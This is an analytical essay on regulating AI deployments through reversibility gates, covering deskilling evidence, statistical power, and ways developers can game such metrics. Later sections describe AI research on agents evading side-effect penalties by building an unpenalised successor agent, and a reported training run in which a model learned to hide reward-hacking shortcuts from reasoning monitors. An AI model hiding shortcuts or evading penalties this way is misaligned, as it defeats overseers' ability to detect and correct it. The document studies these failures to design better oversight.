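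Liu and colleagues took the AI away without warning after roughly ten minutes of use and tested people immediately. Some of the drop could come from irritation or the disruption of changing method, and might pass by the next day. Few studies have waited longer. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes two that did, with opposite results. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained after a week.

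Other trials found neither a lasting gain nor a loss. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for data science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants did better than the control group on the tasks, but no better afterwards at answering technical questions unaided. Wiles and colleagues compare the technology to an exoskeleton, which supports the wearer only while it is on. An employer that withdrew ChatGPT would immediately lose the consultants' extra output. That loss is part of the reversal cost rather than a residual effect, because the consultants would be as capable as they were before.

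*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the improvement remained after participants lost access to the assistant, with no sign of harm to either more or less educated participants. But the follow-up came immediately and did not require participants to apply the skills to a new task, so it is not evidence of lasting learning.

A chess experiment provides the best evidence that small product features can change how much people learn. Researchers, including Hamsa Bastani, put more than 200 students through a 12-week training programme in which the platform offered AI tips at key moments. The two groups differed only in whether students could also press a button for help at any time. Students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How demand AI assistance undermines learning*. Both versions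 would be equally quick to withdraw, so a measure of withdrawal speed would not reflect this difference in learning.

### Whether a lost skill comes back

The evidence that experts lose existing skills comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out growths on the screen. Once it was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226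 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

The fall remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or go without it, so the study shows only that the fall followed the introduction of AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take other patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

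The study's own results give another reason for doubt. In examinations with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below their rate before they had any AI. Deskilling could explain this if the software made up for only part of the loss, but a change in the patients would explain it just as well. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who saw several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had caused clinicians to lose a skill.

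In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
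|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors found more growths while using the software, but almost none of that gain remained in the last phase after the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any deskilling may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

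A recovery of skill would be encouraging for a reversibility gate, but the trial can't confirm one because nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed without AI during the middle phase. They may have lost skill and recovered it, or never lost any. The results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which would matter to patients. Of the seven less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

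Pedersen and colleagues discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years in which they also used AI. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", but three years of ordinary experience could have offset any loss of skill from using AI.

Research on older technology suggests which skills to watch. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If hospital staff follow that pattern, a drill that tests whether nurses can still fill in a triage form will miss the skills that have declined.

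### Beliefs and words

A conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot can change what someone believes for months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory using facts about it. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average relative to the control group, and the effect had not noticeably weakened two months later.

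This study comes close to a test of withdrawal because participants had one conversation and then went two months without another. They were randomly assigned, so the change can be attributed to the conversation. The study measured survey answers, which may differ from how people act.

Political persuasion fades more. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, using 19 language models and more than 700 political issues. Among some participants contacted again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. A single follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect would disappear by the second month or last for years. The paper also reports that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

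The evidence on language is observational. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed transcripts of several hundred thousand academic talks on YouTube and a larger number of podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", noticeably more often. The timing suggests a connection, but Yakura and colleagues did not know which speakers had used ChatGPT. Some may have read from scripts written with its help, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. If people are now learning these words from each other, withdrawing ChatGPT would not stop the words from spreading.

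These studies show that some effects of AI on beliefs outlast the conversation, and that speech changed after a chatbot's release. None of them examined the withdrawal of a system that people had used every day for years, so they can't establish how large the lasting effect of a whole deployment would be.

### Effects too small to detect

A change can be too small to see in any one person and still matter across a population. Suppose AI lowers a skill by 0.02 standard deviations among ten million people, 5% of whom were already below the minimum standard for safe work. If the skill follows a normal distribution, that share rises to about 5.2%, which puts roughly 21,000 more people below the standard.

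To detect such a change, researchers would compare a group that uses AI with a group that doesn't. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of finding a real effect, known as 80% power. If $d$ is the effect in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Because $d$ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

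| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |
| 0.02 | about 39,200 |

A trial with 500 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 or larger, and the change in the example is one-ninth that size. Even if the hospital group split its 2,000 clinicians into two equal groups, it could not reliably detect an effect below about 0.13. If a developer reports that a study of this size found no significant effect, the study has ruled out little except a fairly large effect. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum requirements for statistical power.

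The required sample is often larger, because whole hospitals adopt a system together and people who work in the same place tend to have similar skills. If 2% of the variation in skill lies between hospitals with 200 clinicians each, the required sample rises about fivefold, to about 195,000 clinicians per group, or nearly 1,000 hospitals. Testing people beforehand reduces the required sample. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8, researchers need only 36% as many people, which would lower the original 39,200 per group to about 14,100.

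Members of the comparison group also start using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. An explicit warning reduced this only to 25%, and the researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If 35% of a comparison group uses the system, the difference between the groups shrinks to 65% of the true effect, and the required sample grows from 39,200 people to about 92,900. Once everyone uses the system, there is no difference to measure. Some software developers refused to take part in METR's study because they did not want to work without AI, which shows how early this can happen.

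Researchers could compare people with their own earlier scores instead, but much else changes over several years, as happened at the Polish centres when the screening programme stopped. Skills also take time to form and decay. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 to follow 13 doctors, and the software has usually changed by the end of such a study. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT about two weeks after the paper appeared.

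Developers have enormous records of use, but Fan explains that conversation logs record what people asked for and what they got, and can't show what they could do alone before or afterwards. Ordinary test scores can also mislead. Fan describes an online learning platform where students' scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones after ChatGPT's release. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were learning more.

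### Held-back groups and randomised removal

A developer could preserve a comparison group by choosing at random which users get the system later. This is fairly easy in a staged release, because some hospitals have to wait anyway and the developer only needs to randomize the order. In the example with 1,000 hospitals, holding back 100 for a year would give up 100 units of benefit. It would also reduce the expected reversal cost by 95, because the last hospitals to join add heavily to that cost. The net loss would be only 5, though it would be higher with a flatter cost curve.

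Those 100 hospitals have 20,000 clinicians. If colleagues resemble each other as much as before, comparing these hospitals with the other 900 could detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. That is much smaller than any trial described here could detect, but still more than twice the 0.02 in the example. The developer would also have to make sure that staff at the waiting hospitals did not use a rival product.

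Comparing users with a group that has no access to the AI system works less well for beliefs and language than for skills. A nurse without the assistant doesn't become worse at triage because a nurse in another city has it, but someone who never talks to a chatbot can still pick up its claims and vocabulary from friends who do. The comparison group then changes too, so the measured difference understates the AI system's effect. Withholding access from whole towns or countries would reduce this problem but would leave far fewer groups to compare.

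Regular work without AI could protect skills as well as measure them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends scheduled practice modeled on pilots' recurrent manual training. If every clinician in the ten hospitals wrote notes unaided on two of their 20 monthly shifts, at half an hour per shift, the practice would take 2,000 hours a month. The hospitals could compare performance on those shifts from year to year.

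The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI would be enough to prevent deskilling. Its doctors worked without AI in 47% of the examinations analysed after the software arrived, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice, and their detection rate still fell. The study is evidence about practice only if the fall was real deskilling, in which case frequent practice did not prevent it. Scientific American reported in July 2026 that Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, saw no established solution to deskilling. Practice may need to include feedback, because a doctor who misses a growth without AI usually doesn't find out.

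A better-designed tool might reduce the need for practice. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), earlier research found that assistants that withhold answers can prevent skill loss, but had not shown that their users do better than people who never had AI. The Turkish tutor fits this pattern. A developer that relies on such a design would have to keep it switched on, even though users may prefer a version that gives the answer.

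Randomised removal is the most direct way to learn whether skill returns. A developer takes the system away from a random subset of long-term users and tests them repeatedly. Suppose nurses who lose the assistant score 74 on a set of recorded triage cases the next day and 79 after six months, while nurses who never had it score 81 both times. The immediate loss is seven points, of which five come back. A one-afternoon withdrawal drill would have measured only the first score, so it could not have shown whether the loss was temporary.

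The 81 comes from the held-back group. Without that group, the hospitals could see that scores rose five points after removal, but not how far they remained below what they would otherwise have been. Randomised removal is therefore useful alongside a held-back group but a poor substitute for one. Using recorded cases protects patients. As in a withdrawal drill, nobody should be able to opt out.

Limiting the pace of adoption would allow more time for all of this. Suppose a loss of skill takes three years to become measurable, and 1% of hospitals have the assistant at the start. If that share doubles each year, 8% of hospitals have it when the first results arrive, and the other 92% can still change their plans or serve as a comparison. If the share quadruples each year, it has reached 64% by then. But the limit is justified only if someone measures skills during those three years. It would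 also have to cover rival products, or the share of hospitals without any assistant would shrink just as fast.

### Lasting changes worth keeping

People want many of technology's effects to last, although the discussion so far has treated persistence as a problem. When a school stops using a tutoring program, it hopes that pupils will remember their algebra. In a trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. Tsipursky compares the Turkish trial with a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI's help. If those people keep their new skills after the AI is withdrawn, the deployment has succeeded, but a gate that penalised every residual effect would score it worse than a deployment that taught them nothing.

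Someone who stops believing in a conspiracy theory after talking to GPT-4 Turbo, and still doesn't believe in it two months later, is also better off because the change lasted. But lasting effects are equally useful to someone spreading falsehoods. A gate therefore has to check whether what the system told people was true, since the length of the effect doesn't show whether it was a correction or a deception. Truth is a less decisive test for contested political opinions, where it would also matter whether people knew that the system was trying to persuade them.

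Even losing a skill may not be harmful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills at operations and problem-solving. Plato objected to writing because people would stop using their memories, but few people now regret its spread. The review hypothesises that generative AI could differ, because people can hand over composing their thoughts, as well as storing information and doing arithmetic.

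A workable test for a release gate is whether the fallback, or the people who supervise the system, will need the skill. Nurses must be able to recognise a heart attack if the assistant is withdrawn, and doctors must be able to spot its mistakes while it is in use, so a decline in either skill should count heavily. If clinicians type more slowly, the hospitals can treat that as part of the reversal cost, unless the service floor depends on typing speed, in which case the loss would be serious.

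The formula for residual effects, which multiplies the number of cases by severity and duration, can include benefits by giving them negative severity. But a single total would let one group's gain cancel another's loss. If 1,000 doctors became better at reading scans and 1,000 nurses became worse at triage to the same degree, the total would be zero even though patients with chest pain would still be in danger. The gate should list lasting benefits and harms separately and apply its threshold to the harms. The safety board can then decide openly whether the benefits justify an exception.

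People don't agree on whether some changes are good or bad. Nobody has shown that saying "delve" more often does any harm, and a regulator that tried to protect people's vocabulary would have to decide which words they should use. Regulators can reasonably leave such changes out of a release gate. They have more reason to require a held-back group when a system will advise millions of people on health or politics, because a lasting mistake would do a lot of harm and be hard to detect without one.

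## How a deployment can be made to look reversible, and which tests expose it

When a release depends on a reversibility score, the developer has a reason to raise the score, and the easiest way to do that may leave the system as hard to withdraw as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Charles Goodhart made this observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

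### Four ways a score can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of failure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure is the simplest kind. Any imperfect score is partly luck, so a regulator that picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which would miss many of the best players.

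Suppose a regulator scores deployments for reversibility. The scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and half of their variance is noise, such as whether the drill fell on a quiet day. One deployment scores 70, two standard deviations above average. If the true values and the noise both follow normal distributions, its expected true value is

$$E[G \mid M = 70] = 50 + 0.5 \times (70 - 50) = 60$$

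where $M$ is the score and $G$ the true value. That is only one standard deviation above average on the scale of the scores. True values vary less than scores do, so a 60 is still a good result, about 1.4 of their own standard deviations above average. But the deployment has only about a 2% chance of truly deserving its 70.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, though a regulator can reduce it. Averaging four independent drills cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, so a deployment that averaged 70 would have an expected true value of 66.

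The effect can be much worse if the noise is not normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the goal. A reversibility score could easily have such errors. If nobody connected a hospital's fallback and its log therefore wrongly records an instant handover, that hospital might get the best score in the country.

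Extremal failure happens when a system moves outside the conditions in which the score was accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that under-report wind speed once the wind exceeds their design limit. Similarly, drills at single hospitals may accurately predict how a withdrawal from two hospitals would go, but not a national withdrawal.

Causal failure happens when people change the score without changing the thing it used to indicate. Hospitals with a written fallback plan probably cope better than those without one, because well-run hospitals tend to write plans and to keep enough staff. If a gate requires a plan, badly run hospitals will write one too, without being any better staffed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same failure in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model rewarded for length may write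 longer answers that are no more informative.

In adversarial failure, someone with different goals exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to claim it. A developer that wants to sell to more hospitals has a similar incentive to exploit the gate if it rewards the appearance of reversibility.

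### Ways to pass the gate

The easiest way to make a deployment look reversible is to report the time to halt it as if it were the time to withdraw it. The hospital assistant stops within a minute, but the slowest hospitals need 31 days before they can work without it. The developer could write "one minute" on the form and accurately report what it measured, just as OpenAI's 35-second figure accurately describes stopping model output.

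An unannounced withdrawal drill run by outsiders would expose this. The outsiders raise a mock alarm and measure the time until every hospital meets its service floor without the assistant. But nobody will run a drill for 30 days to check whether a nurse can be hired in that time, so the observers have to estimate hiring time from vacancies and past recruitment, and the developer can dispute their estimate. Managers may also decide faster in a drill than in an emergency because they know the assistant will soon be back.

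A developer can also name a fallback that nobody has used. This is harder to spot because the fallback may exist. Experiments by Waghmare and Sufi on undoing the actions of AI agents show why a declaration is weak evidence. Their classification software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks showed only that the software applies its labels as written. They then tried the recovery procedures themselves. Their draft registry lists saving a set of changes in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, as exactly reversible, but the documented undo command did not fully restore a pending merge of two versions. In another experiment, reopening a closed browser tab could bring back text typed into a plain box but lose text typed into a more elaborate editor in the same browser.

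Buhai's warning about unenforceable certificates also applies to any fallback that is documented but never tested. A drill can address this, but passing one shows only that the fallback worked under that day's conditions. A staff rota that worked in May might fail during a January flu outbreak.

If the developer chooses where to hold the drill, it can choose from the eight hospitals that kept their triage nurses. Outsiders should choose instead, but a random draw may still miss the two unprepared hospitals. Drawing three of the ten gives a 53% chance of including at least one of them, and drawing five gives a 78% chance. Because the slowest hospital determines the time to withdraw, the outsiders should drill all ten. With a thousand hospitals, they could draw some at random and use staffing records to pick others that have cut the most posts.

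Repeating a drill until the deployment passes has much the same effect as choosing an easy drill. If a deployment has a 30% chance of passing any single drill, a developer that runs five has an 83% chance of passing at least once. The regulator should therefore count only drills that the developer registered beforehand, and should see the failures as well as the passes. The developer can still rehearse in private, but that isn't a problem if the rehearsals really train the nurses.

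### Narrow harms and moving targets

A developer can also make a deployment look more reversible by defining harm narrowly. It might propose counting only patients who die in the emergency department during the drill, which would leave out a man who died at home two days after the nurses missed his heart attack.

Waghmare and Sufi's results depended heavily on a definition of this kind. They replayed recorded attacks on AI agents to see how often a software guard would have required a person's approval before the harmful action. When they treated fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data, the guard covered 29 of 29 attacks. When they treated it as ordinary reading, the guard covered 18. Waghmare and Sufi published both figures, but a developer under pressure to pass could publish only the more favorable one. Under the stricter definition, the guard required 1,904 approvals over 1,209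 harmless runs, only nine more than a simpler rule that covered 18 attacks.

The hospitals' safety board should write down the harms and the length of the follow-up before anyone sees a result, and patients' representatives should help write the list. But the list will miss harms nobody has thought of, and slow changes in skill are easy to overlook. If the board adds a harm after a drill, the developer can fairly complain that the standard has changed. One compromise would be to investigate the new harm immediately but count it toward passing only from the next recheck.

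A developer could get around a cap on reversal cost by splitting one large release into several small ones. In the earlier example, withdrawing from $n$ hospitals at once costs $0.005n^2$, so a cap of 50 allows 100 hospitals. Suppose the developer files ten releases of 100 hospitals each, under ten product names. Each has a reversal cost of 50 and passes. The ten reported costs add up to 500, but withdrawing from all 1,000 hospitals in the same week would cost 5,000.

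The gate should therefore count every hospital that uses the system under any name, and require a recheck when the total has grown by, say, a quarter since the last drill. If the threshold applied to each expansion separately, a developer could expand a deployment by 9% a month, to 2.8 times its original size within a year, without triggering a recheck. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as the same system, because two products might share a base model and a fault but have different interfaces and come from different companies.

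A developer might also pass the tests honestly and then make the assistant harder to stop using. It could connect the assistant to the bed-allocation software, have it remember how each doctor likes notes written, and offer a 20% discount to hospitals that close their triage posts. A trigger based on growth would not catch these changes because the number of hospitals stays the same. Han and Boyle's revocability record would cover the new connections, but the gate also needs triggers for stored personal histories and contract terms that reward dependence.

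Triggers like these have two weaknesses. Hospital staff often build their own links between systems, and the developer may not know about them, so inspectors have to check the hospitals' computers as well as the product. And if every software update triggers a recheck, inspectors will soon approve updates without much thought.

### Money set aside for withdrawal

Requiring the developer to deposit the cost of withdrawal in advance discourages several of these tricks. For the ten hospitals, the deposit would be $2.4 million, the estimated cost of the first month without the assistant. If a drill then raises the estimate to $3.6 million, the developer has to add $1.2 million. If the hospitals rehire their triage nurses and the estimate falls, the developer gets money back. The 20% discount for closing triage posts would now reduce the developer's revenue and increase its deposit.

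The deposit is only as accurate as the estimate behind it, so it can supplement the drills but not replace them. It also doesn't help if there are no triage nurses available to hire. And a large developer might hardly notice a deposit that a smaller competitor couldn't afford, so the rule could leave hospitals with fewer rival products to fall back on. Regulators face similar questions about setting money aside in advance in banking and waste storage.

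### The harm a drill can do

Switching off a useful system puts the people who rely on it at risk. Suppose nurses miss 4 of every 100 urgent cases with the assistant and 10 without it. The ten hospitals together see about 55 urgent cases a day. If each hospital holds two two-day drills a year, about 220 urgent patients will arrive during drills, and the nurses will miss about 13 more cases than they would with the assistant.

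Drills could also reduce missed cases in a real withdrawal. Suppose nurses who have never practised would miss 15 cases in 100 instead of 10, and a real withdrawal would last a month, during which about 1,670 urgent patients arrive. Practice would then prevent about 83 missed cases. But if the chance of a withdrawal in any year is one in ten, drills would prevent only about eight missed cases a year on average, so on these figures they would do more harm than good.

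The hospitals can change that result without giving up drills by keeping the assistant running where the nurses can't see it. A doctor watches its rankings and steps in when the nurses put a patient dangerously far down the queue. If the doctor catches four out of five of the extra misses, the drills cause about three a year instead of 13. The doctor's notes also record which cases the nurses got wrong. But nurses who know about the doctor may take more or less care than they would in a real withdrawal.

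In an unannounced drill, the safety board and the duty doctor can know the date while the ward staff don't, and the board can agree beforehand to end the drill if any patient waits longer than the service floor allows. For the note-writing function, a surprise drill takes up some staff time but does little other harm. With a companion chatbot, it could do more harm. Many people were upset when OpenAI removed GPT-4o overnight, and it would be hard to justify doing that to randomly chosen users as a test. Testing on informed volunteers would be more ethical, but the most dependent users would be the least likely to volunteer.

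### Why a small drill may not predict a large withdrawal

When one of ten hospitals runs a drill, the other nine still have the assistant and can lend staff to that hospital, but in a full withdrawal none of them can. With the cost formula above, a joint drill at all ten would cost 0.5, or 0.05 per hospital. A developer that multiplied the per-hospital cost by 1,000 hospitals would predict a cost of 50, exactly at the cap, when the real cost would be 5,000.

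Joint drills of different sizes can reveal part of this. At 10, 20 and 40 hospitals the costs would be 0.5, 2 and 8. The cost quadruples each time the number of hospitals doubles, so the regulator could work out that it grows with the square of that number. But if the agencies run out of nurses at 300 hospitals, a drill at 40 would not show it. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up.

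A regulator can catch some of what drills miss by collecting fallback plans and adding up the resources they require. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals plans to hire six agency nurses, but the agencies have only 2,000 nurses between them. The hospitals are counting on 6,000, and the regulator can find the shortfall without switching anything off.

Short drills also make the fallback look more sustainable than it is. Nurses will work overtime for two days and clinicians will put off paperwork until the assistant returns, but neither group can keep this up for a month. Even if 20 randomly chosen hospitals all pass, as many as 14% of all hospitals could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level.

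### AI agents that evade a penalty

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to train AI agents to keep options open. An agent that learns from a numerical reward may do damage that its designers forgot to penalise, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward for making situations harder to reach:

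$$d_{RR}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is a baseline for comparison, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible situations, and $R(s; x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. An agent that breaks a vase is penalized because it can no longer reach any situation with the vase intact, and the penalty is larger if it breaks a hundred vases.

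A simpler measure checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to avoid breaking the rest. A gate that fails every deployment with any irreversible effect, however small, would create a similar problem.

The choice of baseline also caused problems. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent loses points when the person eats the sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent loses points for leaving the vase intact, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna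 and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and by including delayed effects.

The hospital gate also needs a baseline. Comparing today's staffing with launch day would hold the developer responsible for nurses who would have retired anyway. If the gate instead counts every difference from what would have happened without the assistant, it penalises the developer for anything useful that clinicians learned.

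Turner and colleagues proposed a broader measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It gives the agent a set of other goals, $\mathcal{R}$, and penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue them:

$$d_{AU}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the best result the agent could achieve on goal $r$ from situation $s$. This measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

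Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, found that an agent can avoid the penalty, which measures its own abilities, by building a second agent with the same main goal and no penalty. The first agent then does nothing, which matches the baseline and keeps its penalty at zero, while the second pursues the goal without restriction. A developer could do the same through a partner company. The developer's own assistant would stay small and easy to remove, while the partner's bed-allocation software, which the gate doesn't cover, would take over the work that the hospitals can't do without.

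Researchers disagreed about whether such penalties could work in complex environments. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), maintained that attainable utility preservation scales to them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) described these measures as limited to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require someone to observe the state of the environment. The second view fits hospitals better, since no regulator can observe everything clinicians depend on.

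### Work on the problem since 2025

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead proposes removing the agent's reason to resist correction. The agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by sabotaging the channel through which updates arrive. The method calculates the agent's reward as if it had refused and adds a small bonus if it accepts, which makes accepting the best choice. This made agents more willing to accept correction in simple grid worlds and in tests with language models.

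Hudson also extends the method to agents that create other agents, which addresses Armstrong's loophole. But the extension assumes that designers know which actions create an agent that would resist correction. A regulator would similarly need to know which partner products will make hospitals dependent, and would usually find out only after the hospitals had installed them.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps attainable utility preservation as one part of a larger design. It proves that agents will defer to people as long as the designers can accurately measure obedience, truthfulness, side effects and the other properties in the design, but how to measure them remains an open problem. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust a related penalty after each observed failure to keep the long-run failure rate below a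 target. This helps less when a single failure can do permanent damage.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents working in teams, which could do each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. With the penalty, the share of these risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of agents asking for help fell by the same seven percentage points. So the penalty worked partly by making agents less helpful. Automatic reports on what earlier changes had broken seemed more promising, because agents could keep helping in safer ways. Developers might respond similarly if they saw detailed drill results as well as a pass or a fail.

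A reversibility metric that works while developers fill in the forms by hand might fail once they use a capable AI system to search for the easiest way to pass. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this concern by proving, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect measure will cause a catastrophe unless the measure is specified in astronomical detail, while a less capable agent can do some good with the same measure.

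### A penalty that hid what it punished

In a recent training run at Google, a measure improved while the behaviour it was meant to track got worse. AI models sometimes learn shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended, and developers can catch some of these by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and separate from any released model. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to this written reasoning.

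According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), when training included a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts themselves also increased by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

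Google could tell the run was unsuccessful because it examined the solutions as well as the model's words, which alone would have suggested success. A reversibility gate likewise needs a second source of evidence. If a regulator froze sales whenever hospitals complained too often, the developer might start settling complaints privately, and the regulator would need staffing records or drill results to notice that nothing had improved.

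### Honest optimism

A developer can wrongly pass a reversibility gate without deceiving anyone, just as nobody at Google set out to hide the shortcuts. Suppose a system's true reversal cost is 60, the cap is 50, and developers estimate the cost honestly, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20%. About one in five will estimate it below 50 and pass. The gate therefore selects developers who underestimated the cost, which is another case of regressional failure.

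A safety margin reduces the problem, but it also fails more systems that ought to pass. If the regulator requires an estimate of 40 or less, only about 5% of systems with a true cost of 60 will pass, but more than 70% of systems with an acceptable true cost of 45 will fail. More accurate drills are better than a wide margin, because they reduce both kinds of error.

Waghmare and Sufi's review gives an example of an honest mistake. An AI assistant suggested rating one browser tool as read-only but missed an option that lets the tool write to a file. The reviewers kept the suggestions and the reasons for them on record and reported the error themselves. A developer that makes a mistake like this should have to correct its figure, add to its deposit and pass another drill, and that is probably enough.

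### When gaming pays

Deliberate gaming needs a penalty. If a developer gains $G$ by passing when it should have failed, inspectors detect the deception with probability $p$, and the penalty is $F$, then gaming pays when

$$G > p\,F$$

Suppose early access to a national market is worth $200 million and inspectors catch one deception in ten. The penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter a developer that cares only about money. If the regulator also takes back the $200 million whenever it detects the deception, the additional penalty still has to exceed $1.8 billion.

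Few regulators could impose a fine of that size, and many developers could not pay it. Better detection is usually more realistic. If inspectors catch half of all deceptions, any penalty above $400 million is enough. Repeated inspections also help. Five independent inspections, each with a 10% chance of catching the deception, have a 41% chance of catching it at least once, which lowers the necessary penalty to about $490 million. The inspections have to be independent, because five teams that all accept the developer's choice of hospitals will probably miss the same thing.

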